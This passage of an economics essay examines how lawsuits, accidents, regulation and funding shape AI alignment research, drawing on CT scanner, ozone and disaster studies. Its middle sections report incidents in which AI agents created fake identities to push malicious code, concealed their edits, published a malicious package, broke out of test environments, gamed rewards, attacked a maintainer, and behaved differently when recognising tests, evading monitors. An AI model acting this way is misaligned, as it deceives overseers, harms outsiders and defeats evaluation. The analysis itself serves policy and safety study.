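The companies did change their products. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations and added parental controls. In October 2025, it reported that new training had cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence by 65 to 80 percent. The new training is alignment research, but the age limit and parental controls mostly restrict who can use the product and how.

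It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused, because the deaths also attracted wide publicity, and regulators and legislators were investigating chatbots in the same months. Publicity alone can change what firms invent, as it did after accidents with radiation scanners. A settlement also leaves other developers without a ruling on how much care the law requires.

Sometimes the company that uses an AI system is held liable instead of its developer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong answers about fares. The ruling gives airlines a reason to demand more accurate chatbots, much as malpractice suits gave doctors a reason to demand safer devices.

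### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is closer to strict liability. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. Galasso and Luo note that businesses mainly objected that the reform would hold back innovation.

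The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. This could matter a lot for AI, because only the developer may have the records that show why a model acted as it did. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to help victims prove negligence by AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

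A manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. For concealed misalignment, the defence could weaken the incentive to do research, as a negligence rule does. As long as no method can detect a particular type of deception, a developer may be able to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Once a researcher publishes a reliable test, no developer can make that argument.

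The directive also excludes many outsiders, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for injuries (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to their property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the company would have to rely on other laws.

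## Accidents and the research that follows them

An accident can change what firms invent even if nobody sues, because it can change how firms view the danger, what customers will pay for, and which lawsuits and rules people expect.

These effects are hard to separate because the same news reaches everyone at once. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers. US Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions on August 10 and wrote again on September 2 to complain that its answers were insufficient (Casar 2026). If Anthropic spends more on alignment this year, the reason could be Congress, its customers, its staff or its own view of the danger.

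One study comes close to isolating the effect of inventors' beliefs. Keding and Ritterrath (2025), in *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, linked French and German inventors to records of natural disasters. Inventors whom a disaster had personally affected later produced 8.2 percent more green patents, while their other patents did not change. These inventors mostly face the same laws and buyers as unaffected inventors nearby. The extra patents were mainly for cutting emissions, which does little to protect an inventor's own town, so local demand is an unlikely explanation. Researchers at an AI company might similarly choose different projects after an incident, even if their budget stays the same.

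### The CT scanner overdoses

A CT scanner combines X-rays taken from many angles into a picture of the inside of the body. More radiation gives a clearer picture. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings a year earlier so that doctors could see blood flow better. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. In a 2002 survey, 3 percent of patients believed that CT scans increase the risk of cancer, compared with 25 percent in a 2010 survey.

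Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used these events to study how fear of a product affects research on it. They compared eight patent categories for controlling radiation or protecting people from it with 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine. After 2010 the average radiation-safety category gained about 1.8 patents a year relative to the others, an increase of roughly 110 percent over the 1.6 or so it would have had without the accidents.

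This comparison could exaggerate the increase, because many companies file patents in both groups and may have moved engineers from one to the other. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared the radiation-safety patents with patents on MRI, ultrasound and medical implants, and found increases of 56 to 87 percent. When they used implants as the comparison and left out every company that patented in both groups, the increase was 36 percent. The accidents clearly changed the direction of research, but the estimated size of the change depends a lot on the comparison.

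Companies also brought more products to market. Applications to the FDA for radiation scanners rose by about 30 percent relative to other devices, and almost all of the increase came from applications that mentioned radiation dose.

Some of the new features were simple, such as a display of the dose and an alert when it was too high. Others required iterative reconstruction, a different way of turning X-ray data into a picture. Engineers had known about this method since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce a single slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. It could cut the dose by up to 90 percent. Even with modern computers it was slower, and at first the pictures looked so artificial that radiologists needed retraining. Manufacturers could sell it only once hospitals were willing to accept these drawbacks.

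Galasso and Luo conclude that customer demand drove most of the research. High-radiation scans fell by about 20 percent relative to other scans and had not recovered by 2017, yet hospitals became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. The most likely explanation for hospitals buying more scanners while using them less is that they wanted safer ones.

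They also considered other explanations. Regulation does not explain the work on iterative reconstruction, because the FDA found that the manufacturers had broken no rules, and it recommended only the simpler features. The manufacturers probably learned little about the danger from the accidents, since they had long known how much radiation their scanners used. Customer demand may have played a part, as one industry insider said that before the accidents doctors had mainly wanted to "see more stuff". However, hospitals want safer scanners partly because they fear being sued, so some of this demand is an indirect effect of liability.

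Siemens and Philips also responded, although the overdoses happened on scanners made by GE and Toshiba. The five largest manufacturers increased their radiation-safety patents by about 280 percent, compared with 110 percent for smaller inventors. If AI is similar, an accident at one frontier developer could increase alignment research at all of them.

The cases differ mainly in who gets hurt. When a machine overdoses a hospital's own patient, the hospital has a strong reason to pay for a safer machine. When an AI agent attacks a stranger, its user has no such reason, so the accident has to prompt safety research mainly through the developer's own beliefs, its staff, and the threat of lawsuits and rules.

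### Floods, droughts and earthquakes

In *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, Miao and Popp (2013) looked for the same pattern after natural disasters, using data on up to 30 countries over about 25 years. They matched each type of disaster with inventions that protect people from it, such as earthquake-resistant buildings and crops that survive drought.

Miao and Popp found that patents rose with the damage from disasters. An extra 1,000 earthquake deaths led to about 19 to 24 percent more patents on earthquake-resistant buildings over the following five years. An extra 1,000 flood deaths over six years raised flood-control patents by 88 percent, and an extra $1 billion in drought losses raised patents on drought-resistant crops by about 20 percent. A well-prepared country suffers less from the same earthquake, so Miao and Popp also used the physical strength of disasters to predict the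 damage. The earthquake results were similar.

Innovation after earthquakes came slowly for buildings but faster for earthquake detectors. Miao and Popp suggest that governments may revise building codes after a bad earthquake, which would keep demand high for years. Part of the apparent response to the disaster may therefore be a response to regulation.

Disasters abroad had much weaker effects. Foreign floods and droughts led to some additional patents, but foreign earthquakes did not increase patents on earthquake-resistant buildings. Miao and Popp conclude that private firms are unlikely to develop protection against climate damage until they have experienced it, and that governments may need to pay for research before then.

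This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The main estimates compare each country with itself over time, so they leave out research that a country does steadily because it knows it is at risk. Japanese engineers, for example, may work on earthquakes every year, whether or not there has been a recent one. The study shows that damage leads to more research, but not how little there would be without damage.

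### When an accident shrinks the industry

An accident can also reduce research, because fear lowers demand for risky products as well as raising it for safe ones. In Galasso and Luo's model, total research is likely to rise if the product can be made much safer, as CT scanners could. It can fall if the product is already about as safe as the science allows.

Nuclear power shows how far demand can fall after an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities cancelled many planned reactors, although rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already led them to cancel others. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last three in 2023. A company that cannot sell reactors has little reason to develop a safer one, even if one is scientifically possible.

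This makes nuclear patents hard to interpret. The total may fall after an accident even if the remaining engineers spend more of their time on safety. A serious AI accident could have the same two effects. It might lead developers to abandon a use such as autonomous control of power grids, and research on making that use safe would probably stop too.

### The attack during a British test

The best-documented AI incident comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to see the most the models could do.

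An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

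AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

A mistake in the test's setup was partly to blame. In some runs it led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed and attacked outsiders anyway. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

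### What the companies did next

AISI's test was one of several such incidents that summer. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three break-ins, which it disclosed on July 30. Anthropic learned from a competitor's accident much faster than builders learned from foreign earthquakes.

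The most serious of Anthropic's incidents again involved Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) reports that the model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The test's instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was not.

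The table sorts what OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did after these incidents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | More isolated test environments with fewer weaknesses | Stronger isolation, and rules for outside testers | Internet access only where staff can justify it |
| Monitoring | Alerts within 30 minutes, then an automatic pause | A live monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the task | Live monitoring of tests |
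| Paused work | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned runs for longer | Some cyber tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Its riskiest cyber tests, until about October |
| Research | Investigation of the break-in | Experiments on cheating during training, and new tests for reckless behavior | Simulated repeats of the attack, and a new test for unreleased models |

OpenAI incurred noticeable costs even though no court or regulator had ordered it to pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said it had "incurred great cost", and that experts estimated the computing cost of its investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. An incident can therefore increase the share of the harm that a developer itself bears, even without a lawsuit, if the developer feels it has to stop work and investigate.

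Most of these responses are patches, monitors and pauses, which prevent a repeat without reducing the model's tendency to attack. They resemble the dose alerts on CT scanners. One would expect such responses in the first months, since the rise in radiation-safety patents did not become statistically clear until 2013. The AI counterpart of iterative reconstruction would be a new training method, perhaps one that made models more trustworthy but somewhat reduced their performance.

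Some of Anthropic's work was research of this deeper kind. Fortune (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI trace part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. If a task is badly designed, the model can earn its reward by cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. To satisfy a grader, it was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, which suggests that fixing the tasks should make models safer.

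Some of Anthropic's safety work in 2026 had causes other than the July incidents. In February it undid three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. An economist who compared the company's safety work in 2025 and late 2026 would wrongly attribute all of these changes to the incidents.

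The April work shows that a developer can respond to warnings that only its own staff have seen. But it did not cover tests run by outside partners, where the July break-ins happened.

### The weakness of waiting for accidents

Research that follows an accident tends to focus on that accident. Anthropic says its tests for unreleased models "did not anticipate" the July incidents, though the tests now cover them. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It expects that other gaps remain.

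A monitor designed to catch the last failure can still miss it. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the PyPI attack, the live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as having no real stakes.

Attention can also fade, and Miao and Popp cite earlier research which found that experiencing a disaster usually makes people better prepared, but sometimes only briefly. A rational firm should forget slowly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its models are dangerous. Without alignment research, the budget model's $50 billion failure would happen in one year out of ten if they are dangerous and one year out of a hundred if they are not. The developer therefore puts the overall chance of failure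 at 1.9 percent a year, and if it bears 10 percent of the harm, it spends nothing on alignment.

After one failure, the developer should raise its estimate of the chance that its models are dangerous from 10 to 53 percent. Its estimate of the yearly risk rises to 5.7 percent, and it spends $105 million on alignment research. Five years without another failure should reduce that spending only to $85 million, even if the developer ignores the possibility that its own research prevented failures. It would take about 23 years without a failure to justify spending nothing again.

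A developer that cut its budget after two quiet years would therefore be discounting past accidents faster than the evidence justifies, unless its new models were really different. AI developers can always argue that their new models are different, since they replace them every few months. The CT scanner case is more encouraging, because the gap in radiation-safety patents was still growing several years after the accidents. Industry standards that included the new safety features may have helped.

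The most serious objection is that some failures cannot be repaired. Hospitals could keep using CT scanners after the overdoses, and manufacturers had years to improve them. If an AI system permanently escaped human control or caused a global catastrophe, people might have no chance to use what they learned.

### Learning from near misses and staged tests

Supporters of learning from experience can reply that smaller events provide the same warning with much less harm. Suppose near misses are five times as common as failures, whether or not the developer's models are dangerous. One near miss is then as informative as one failure, so the developer in the example should raise its spending to the same $105 million after a near miss. It can expect a near miss much sooner than a failure, and no one suffers the $50 billion of harm.

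Events in the summer of 2026 support this reply. The British test caused no known harm, yet it contributed to new monitoring, a pause in work and experiments on why models attack. Smaller events can also prompt research. When a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Anthropic (2026) cites this as a real-world warning sign in a study that tested models from six developers for similar behavior in simulations.

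But a near miss prompts research only if people treat it as a warning. A manager could look at the British test and conclude that human reviewers catch such attacks. Miao and Popp also cite research finding that disasters with minor damage did little to change how people saw the risk or prepared for it.

Somebody also has to notice the near miss before anyone can learn from it. AISI discovered the attack because its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, but the company did not find out until August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

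Staged tests do not depend on luck in this way, because researchers can create the situation they want to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with its cyber filters turned off, in hacking exercises that were fully simulated and harmed no one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. So two months after the Hugging Face break-in, a newer model could still be more prone to attack, although OpenAI may have done much of its training before the break-in.

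Test results are hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic staged a version of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI attack, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. Improved training would mean that research has made progress since Mythos 5, but an improvement that depends on recognising the test might disappear outside it.

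Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 also described its situation as a simulation while it was attacking real people. The recommendation does not help with the opposite problem, where a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

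Outside testing also depends on developers agreeing to it. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) shows that its riskiest cyber tests were still on hold that month because of the July incident. The accident had therefore interrupted some of the testing that might have helped predict another.

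## Why research can start before a rule or an accident, and why it often does not

A firm sets its research budget by what it expects, so a believable threat can change the budget before it is carried out. Suppose the developer in the budget model bears 10 percent of the harm from a failure and thinks there is an even chance that a new law will raise its share to 20 percent by the time its research is finished. Its expected share is then 15 percent, and it should spend $132 million on alignment instead of $92 million. Before the legislature has voted, spending should therefore rise by $40 million, more than half of the increase the law would produce.

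This works in reverse too. If the chance of the law falls to zero, the extra $40 million goes with it.

### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs might break down the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Some CFC producers, including DuPont, the largest, began looking for substitutes. The American government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and proposed in 1980 to freeze their other uses. But industry blocked the freeze, and the administration that took office in 1981 strongly opposed regulation.

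The research stopped at about that time. Dugoua (2023) explains in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless a rule required it. DuPont resumed the work in 1986, when the chemistry had changed little in five years but regulation was again a prospect. Scientists had reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica the year before, and governments were preparing to negotiate a treaty.

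Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban trade with those countries in products made with CFCs. A manufacturer could therefore expect its competitors to face the same limits, and a government that left the treaty would have hurt its own exporters.

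To measure the effect on research, Dugoua counted the patents and scientific papers that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes, and compared them with those mentioning industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents or papers on the substitutes, and the numbers were flat. Afterwards patents on the average substitute rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and papers by more than 500 percent. The rise became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for papers.

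Those percentages are probably too high, because about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one substitute and so are counted more than once. When Dugoua counted each document once and compared the total with a weighted mix of other chemicals, the increases were about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for papers. An earlier forecast was that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. Dividing the increase in patents by that price rise gives an elasticity of only 0.14 to 0.27, which is below Popp's long-run figure for energy, so the research boom was large because the expected price rise was enormous.

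The estimates also cover more than the effect of signing the treaty, because the period Dugoua studied includes later rules. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed to a complete ban, and the United States passed its own law in 1990. The first target was modest, and diplomats had tried and failed to get a full ban in 1987. In Dugoua's reading, the modest target made firms start work, which lowered the expected cost of going further, and governments could then agree to stricter limits than had been possible before.

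### How much of the research came first

In a rival account, the treaty succeeded because industry already had a substitute for CFCs. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the treaty was signed, and the head of its CFC division spoke openly of a large new market. If this account is right, the treaty mostly revealed inventions that DuPont had been withholding.

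Dugoua tested this by looking at monthly patent applications. A company with finished but unpatented inventions would have rushed to file them once the treaty made them valuable, before a competitor did. Instead, applications rose gradually, and most of those from DuPont and its rival Allied came after 1989. Both firms did file some important patents within weeks of the signing, so they had probably started work on a few inventions before it.

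The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different stages of the work. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but nobody knew whether they were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or how to redesign millions of machines to run on them. Companies put off that expensive work until they expected a rule. Similarly, some alignment methods have been published and tested on small models, but no developer has paid to make them work on its largest ones.

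The expected rule is the most likely cause of the boom. Public alarm might also explain it, since pictures of the ozone hole became famous at about the same time, but patents rose sharply even for nearly all of the six substitutes used only in applications consumers never see, such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Dugoua also knows of no grant or subsidy programme for this research. Ozone is therefore one of the better pieces of evidence that regulation can act as a signal to firms.

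It is a weaker case for acting very early. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and the leading firms did almost nothing for about five of them. The spray-can ban did not help, because manufacturers could comply by using pumps and roll-on sticks that already existed. The number of patents on the 14 substitutes did not change.

### Waiting to see whether a rule will last

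Even a firm that thinks a rule is more likely than not may do better to delay research. It cannot recover the money it spends if the rule is dropped, but if it waits, it can still decide later. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value."

Suppose a new law would make a method for detecting deception worth $200 million to a developer, and the research costs $80 million. A court will decide within a year whether the law stands. If the developer waits for the ruling, the method will come a year later and be worth only $180 million, but the developer will not waste $80 million if the court strikes down the law.

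| Chance that the law survives | Expected gain from starting now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$20 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $50 million |
| 70% | $60 million | $70 million |
| 90% | $100 million | $90 million |

The developer expects the research to be profitable once the chance of survival passes 40 percent, but it will rightly wait to start until the chance reaches 80 percent.

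How long firms wait depends on how much they would lose by waiting. If a year's delay cut the method's value to $120 million, perhaps because the law set a deadline soon after the ruling, the developer would start research when the probability reached 50 percent. A near deadline therefore has some of the same effect as a certain one, provided the firm doesn't think it can get the deadline postponed.

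The same doubt does not hold back capability research, because a model that writes better code will sell whether or not the court upholds the law. Uncertainty about policy therefore leads a developer to spend less of its budget on alignment, even when it expects the law to be fairly strict on average. Developers in the United States already face this uncertainty, because federal agencies have orders to challenge state AI laws.

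### Research that pays off late

Even with certainty, firms would still neglect research with a distant reward. The best evidence comes from a study of cancer drugs, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams.

A drug company usually files its patent before it begins testing a drug on patients, and the patent runs for 20 years from filing. Each extra year of testing therefore leaves one less year of protected sales. A trial must usually run long enough to show that patients live longer, so a drug for people who are likely to die within months can reach the market much sooner than one for people who may live for a decade.

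Budish and his co-authors therefore used the five-year survival rate for each type and stage of cancer as a measure of how long a trial would take, and compared it with the number of trials between 1973 and 2011. There were about 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where roughly one patient in ten survives five years. There were about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where about seven in ten survive. Overall, cancers with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9 percent fewer trials.

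Early and late cancers also differ in other ways. Surgery often cures the early ones, and dying patients may accept risks that others would not. So the researchers turned to blood cancers, for which regulators have long accepted blood counts and similar measures in place of survival. Companies can get those results quickly even if patients live for years, and the link between long survival and few trials was much weaker for these cancers. The researchers also found that every drug approved for preventing cancer had either relied on a substitute measure like these or gone through publicly funded trials. They estimated that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

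AI developers rarely depend on patents for their training methods, so patent expiry matters little to them, but impatience matters a lot. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that rivals copy a method or a new design makes it useless, a $100 million benefit is worth $80 million today if it arrives after one year and $33 million if it arrives after five, before any interest. Work on failures that appear only in much stronger systems is like a prevention trial in that its benefits arrive late.

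A stand-in would also help alignment research, in the form of a measurement on today's models that reliably predicts how stronger ones will behave. Doctors came to trust blood counts by watching what later happened to patients, but researchers cannot yet observe how stronger models behave because those models don't exist. A model that recognises a test can also score well for the wrong reason. Drug regulators have had failures with stand-ins too, including some that improved under treatment while patients lived no longer.

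### Too few people to hire

Funding may also arrive before there are enough researchers to hire, because training a scientist takes years. Most of the cost of research is pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee compared American research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers. When federal spending rose, their pay rose significantly, especially for groups close to defence work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee calculated that economists who ignored this rise in pay had overestimated the effect of research funding by 30 to 50 percent.

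If a 10 percent larger budget raises pay by 3 percent, for example, it buys a little under 7 percent more work. Firms that received none of the money must also pay the higher salaries, so they may do less research. An AI company that doubles its alignment team by hiring from rivals, universities and government institutes will report a large increase, even though total alignment research hardly grows. Over time, higher pay does increase research by attracting students into the field, but this happens slowly.

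Dugoua and Gerarden show how much innovation depends on the inventors already working in a field. They followed about 870,000 inventors with patents in electricity generation. In a typical year, 30 percent of active inventors had recently worked only on clean energy, 60 percent had worked only on fossil fuels or on burning fuels more efficiently, and 10 percent had worked on both. A 10 percent rise in the price of natural gas led established clean inventors to produce about 5 percent more clean patents.

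More than half of clean patents ordinarily come from people who have never had one before, but these newcomers matter much less when gas prices change. Dugoua and Gerarden estimate where the extra patents would come from if gas prices rose for ten years by the social cost of carbon.

| Source of clean patents | Usual share | Share of the extra patents |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors with earlier clean patents | 46% | 71% |
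| People with no earlier patents | 32% | 23% |
| Inventors from fossil fuels and related fields | 4% | 7% |
| Inventors from outside energy | 19% | about zero |

The ozone case looks similar. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had no earlier experience with them, but the other 13 percent filed 57 percent of the patents.

A new liability rule would probably act in the same way at first, by getting more out of existing alignment teams, so the size of those teams when it takes effect would limit the response. This is a reason to train people before the incentive arrives, although researchers should be able to switch fields more easily in AI than in energy. Alignment and capability researchers train the same kinds of models with the same tools, whereas an expert on coal boilers knows little about solar cells. The more likely obstacle at an AI company is that capability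 teams don't want to give up their researchers.

### Lags of years and a field that moves in months

Patents took about two years to respond clearly to the Montreal Protocol, and half of their response to energy prices took nearly four years. Those lags did limited harm because refrigerators and power stations changed little in that time, whereas AI systems will change a lot over similar periods.

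The evaluator METR tracks models' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would double almost seven times in the two years of the ozone lag, and models would be handling tasks about 100 times as long. Over the energy lag, the horizon would double twelve times.

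Those figures come from tasks with clear answers, and ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam finds that the gap has been growing. If it instead stayed constant at 33 times, real work would be only about a year and a half behind the trend.

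So the comparison in doublings overstates how fast AI changes in practice, but a four-year lag would be harmless only if the overstatement were very large.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

The obvious reply is that AI will speed up the response too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

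OpenAI expects alignment to benefit from this too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built what it calls an automated research intern and aims to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that could also work on safety and alignment.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one example, an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a standing problem in alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment measured the gap between how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. A group of AI agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute.

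Agents that cost roughly $22 an hour remove much of Goolsbee's bottleneck, because a developer can run more of them without bidding up salaries, although it has to find the chips. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The scoring rules matter most because agents work best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much capability research. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model made the code that trains a small AI run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Agents seem to help just as much with alignment problems that have a score, but there is no score for finding a failure that nobody has thought to look for.

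METR tried something close to this by asking models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. But models are improving, and METR rates the newest "borderline above the bar" on such work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

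Parts of capability research are also hard to automate. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), but they fail about three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. Capability and alignment research differ in degree, and a simple calculation shows why that could still matter. Suppose agents do checkable work ten times as fast as people and do not speed up the rest. A four-year capability project would then take about 13 months if 80 percent of its work is checkable, while a four-year alignment project would take more than two years if only half of its work is.

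Errors are also harder to notice in alignment research than in capability research. If an agent botches or sabotages a capability experiment, the new model performs worse and somebody investigates. A botched or sabotaged search for deception finds nothing, and developers have less reason to investigate because they hoped for that result. They will therefore need people to check alignment work for longer than capability work, and those people are scarce.

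None of this speeds up courts or legislatures, so a developer waiting to see whether a law survives will wait just as long. Faster progress does ease the problem of distant rewards, because a failure that seemed five years away may now be one or two years away, which gives a firm more reason to prepare for it.

Cheaper alignment research could also lead firms that now spend nothing on it to start. In the budget model, a developer that loses 50 cents of profit for each dollar it moves to alignment starts spending once it bears 6 percent of the harm. If AI makes alignment research twice as productive, and the profit lost per dollar also doubles because the same chips now achieve more in capability research, the developer starts at 4 percent. But if the lost profit quadruples to $2, the threshold returns to 6 percent, so the developer starts no earlier than it would have without the productivity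 gains.

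## Instruments that could bring alignment funding forward

To get alignment research started before an accident or a court ruling, a government or charity has to change what somebody can gain or lose by doing it now. Some instruments, which economists call push funding, pay for the research itself. Others, called pull instruments, promise to pay for or require a result once it exists.

| Instrument | What triggers payment | Who pays | What somebody has to verify |
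|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | A method meets a published standard | The sponsor | That the method works |
| Advance market commitment | Customers buy a product that meets a specification | The sponsor and the customers | That the product meets the specification |
| Grant | The sponsor approves a research plan | A government or charity | That the researchers did the work |
| Tax credit | A firm reports alignment spending | Taxpayers | That the money went to alignment |
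| Minimum share | The law takes effect | The developer and its customers | How the developer uses its budget or compute |
| Compulsory insurance pool | The yearly premium falls due | The developers | How risky each developer is |
| Penalty tied to a test | A model fails the test | The developer | That the model behaves the same way outside the test |

Spending is easier to check than results, but a developer can spend a lot on alignment research without making its models any safer.

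### Paying for results

Suppose a sponsor offers $500 million for a method that reliably detects when an AI agent is hiding its goals. A developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of winning after three years of research. If it discounts future income at 10 percent a year, the prize is worth about $75 million to it today, enough to justify a $60 million project. If it thinks the sponsor is only 50 percent likely to pay, the value falls to $38 million and it does not start. It would need to be about 80 percent sure of payment to go ahead. A sponsor can give that assurance by handing the $500 million to a third party at the outset, but a legislature that votes on its budget every year may be reluctant to do this.

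The prize also has to cover the profit the developer gives up elsewhere. If the developer loses 50 cents of profit for each dollar it moves to alignment, the project's full cost is $90 million, and the prize has to be about $600 million.

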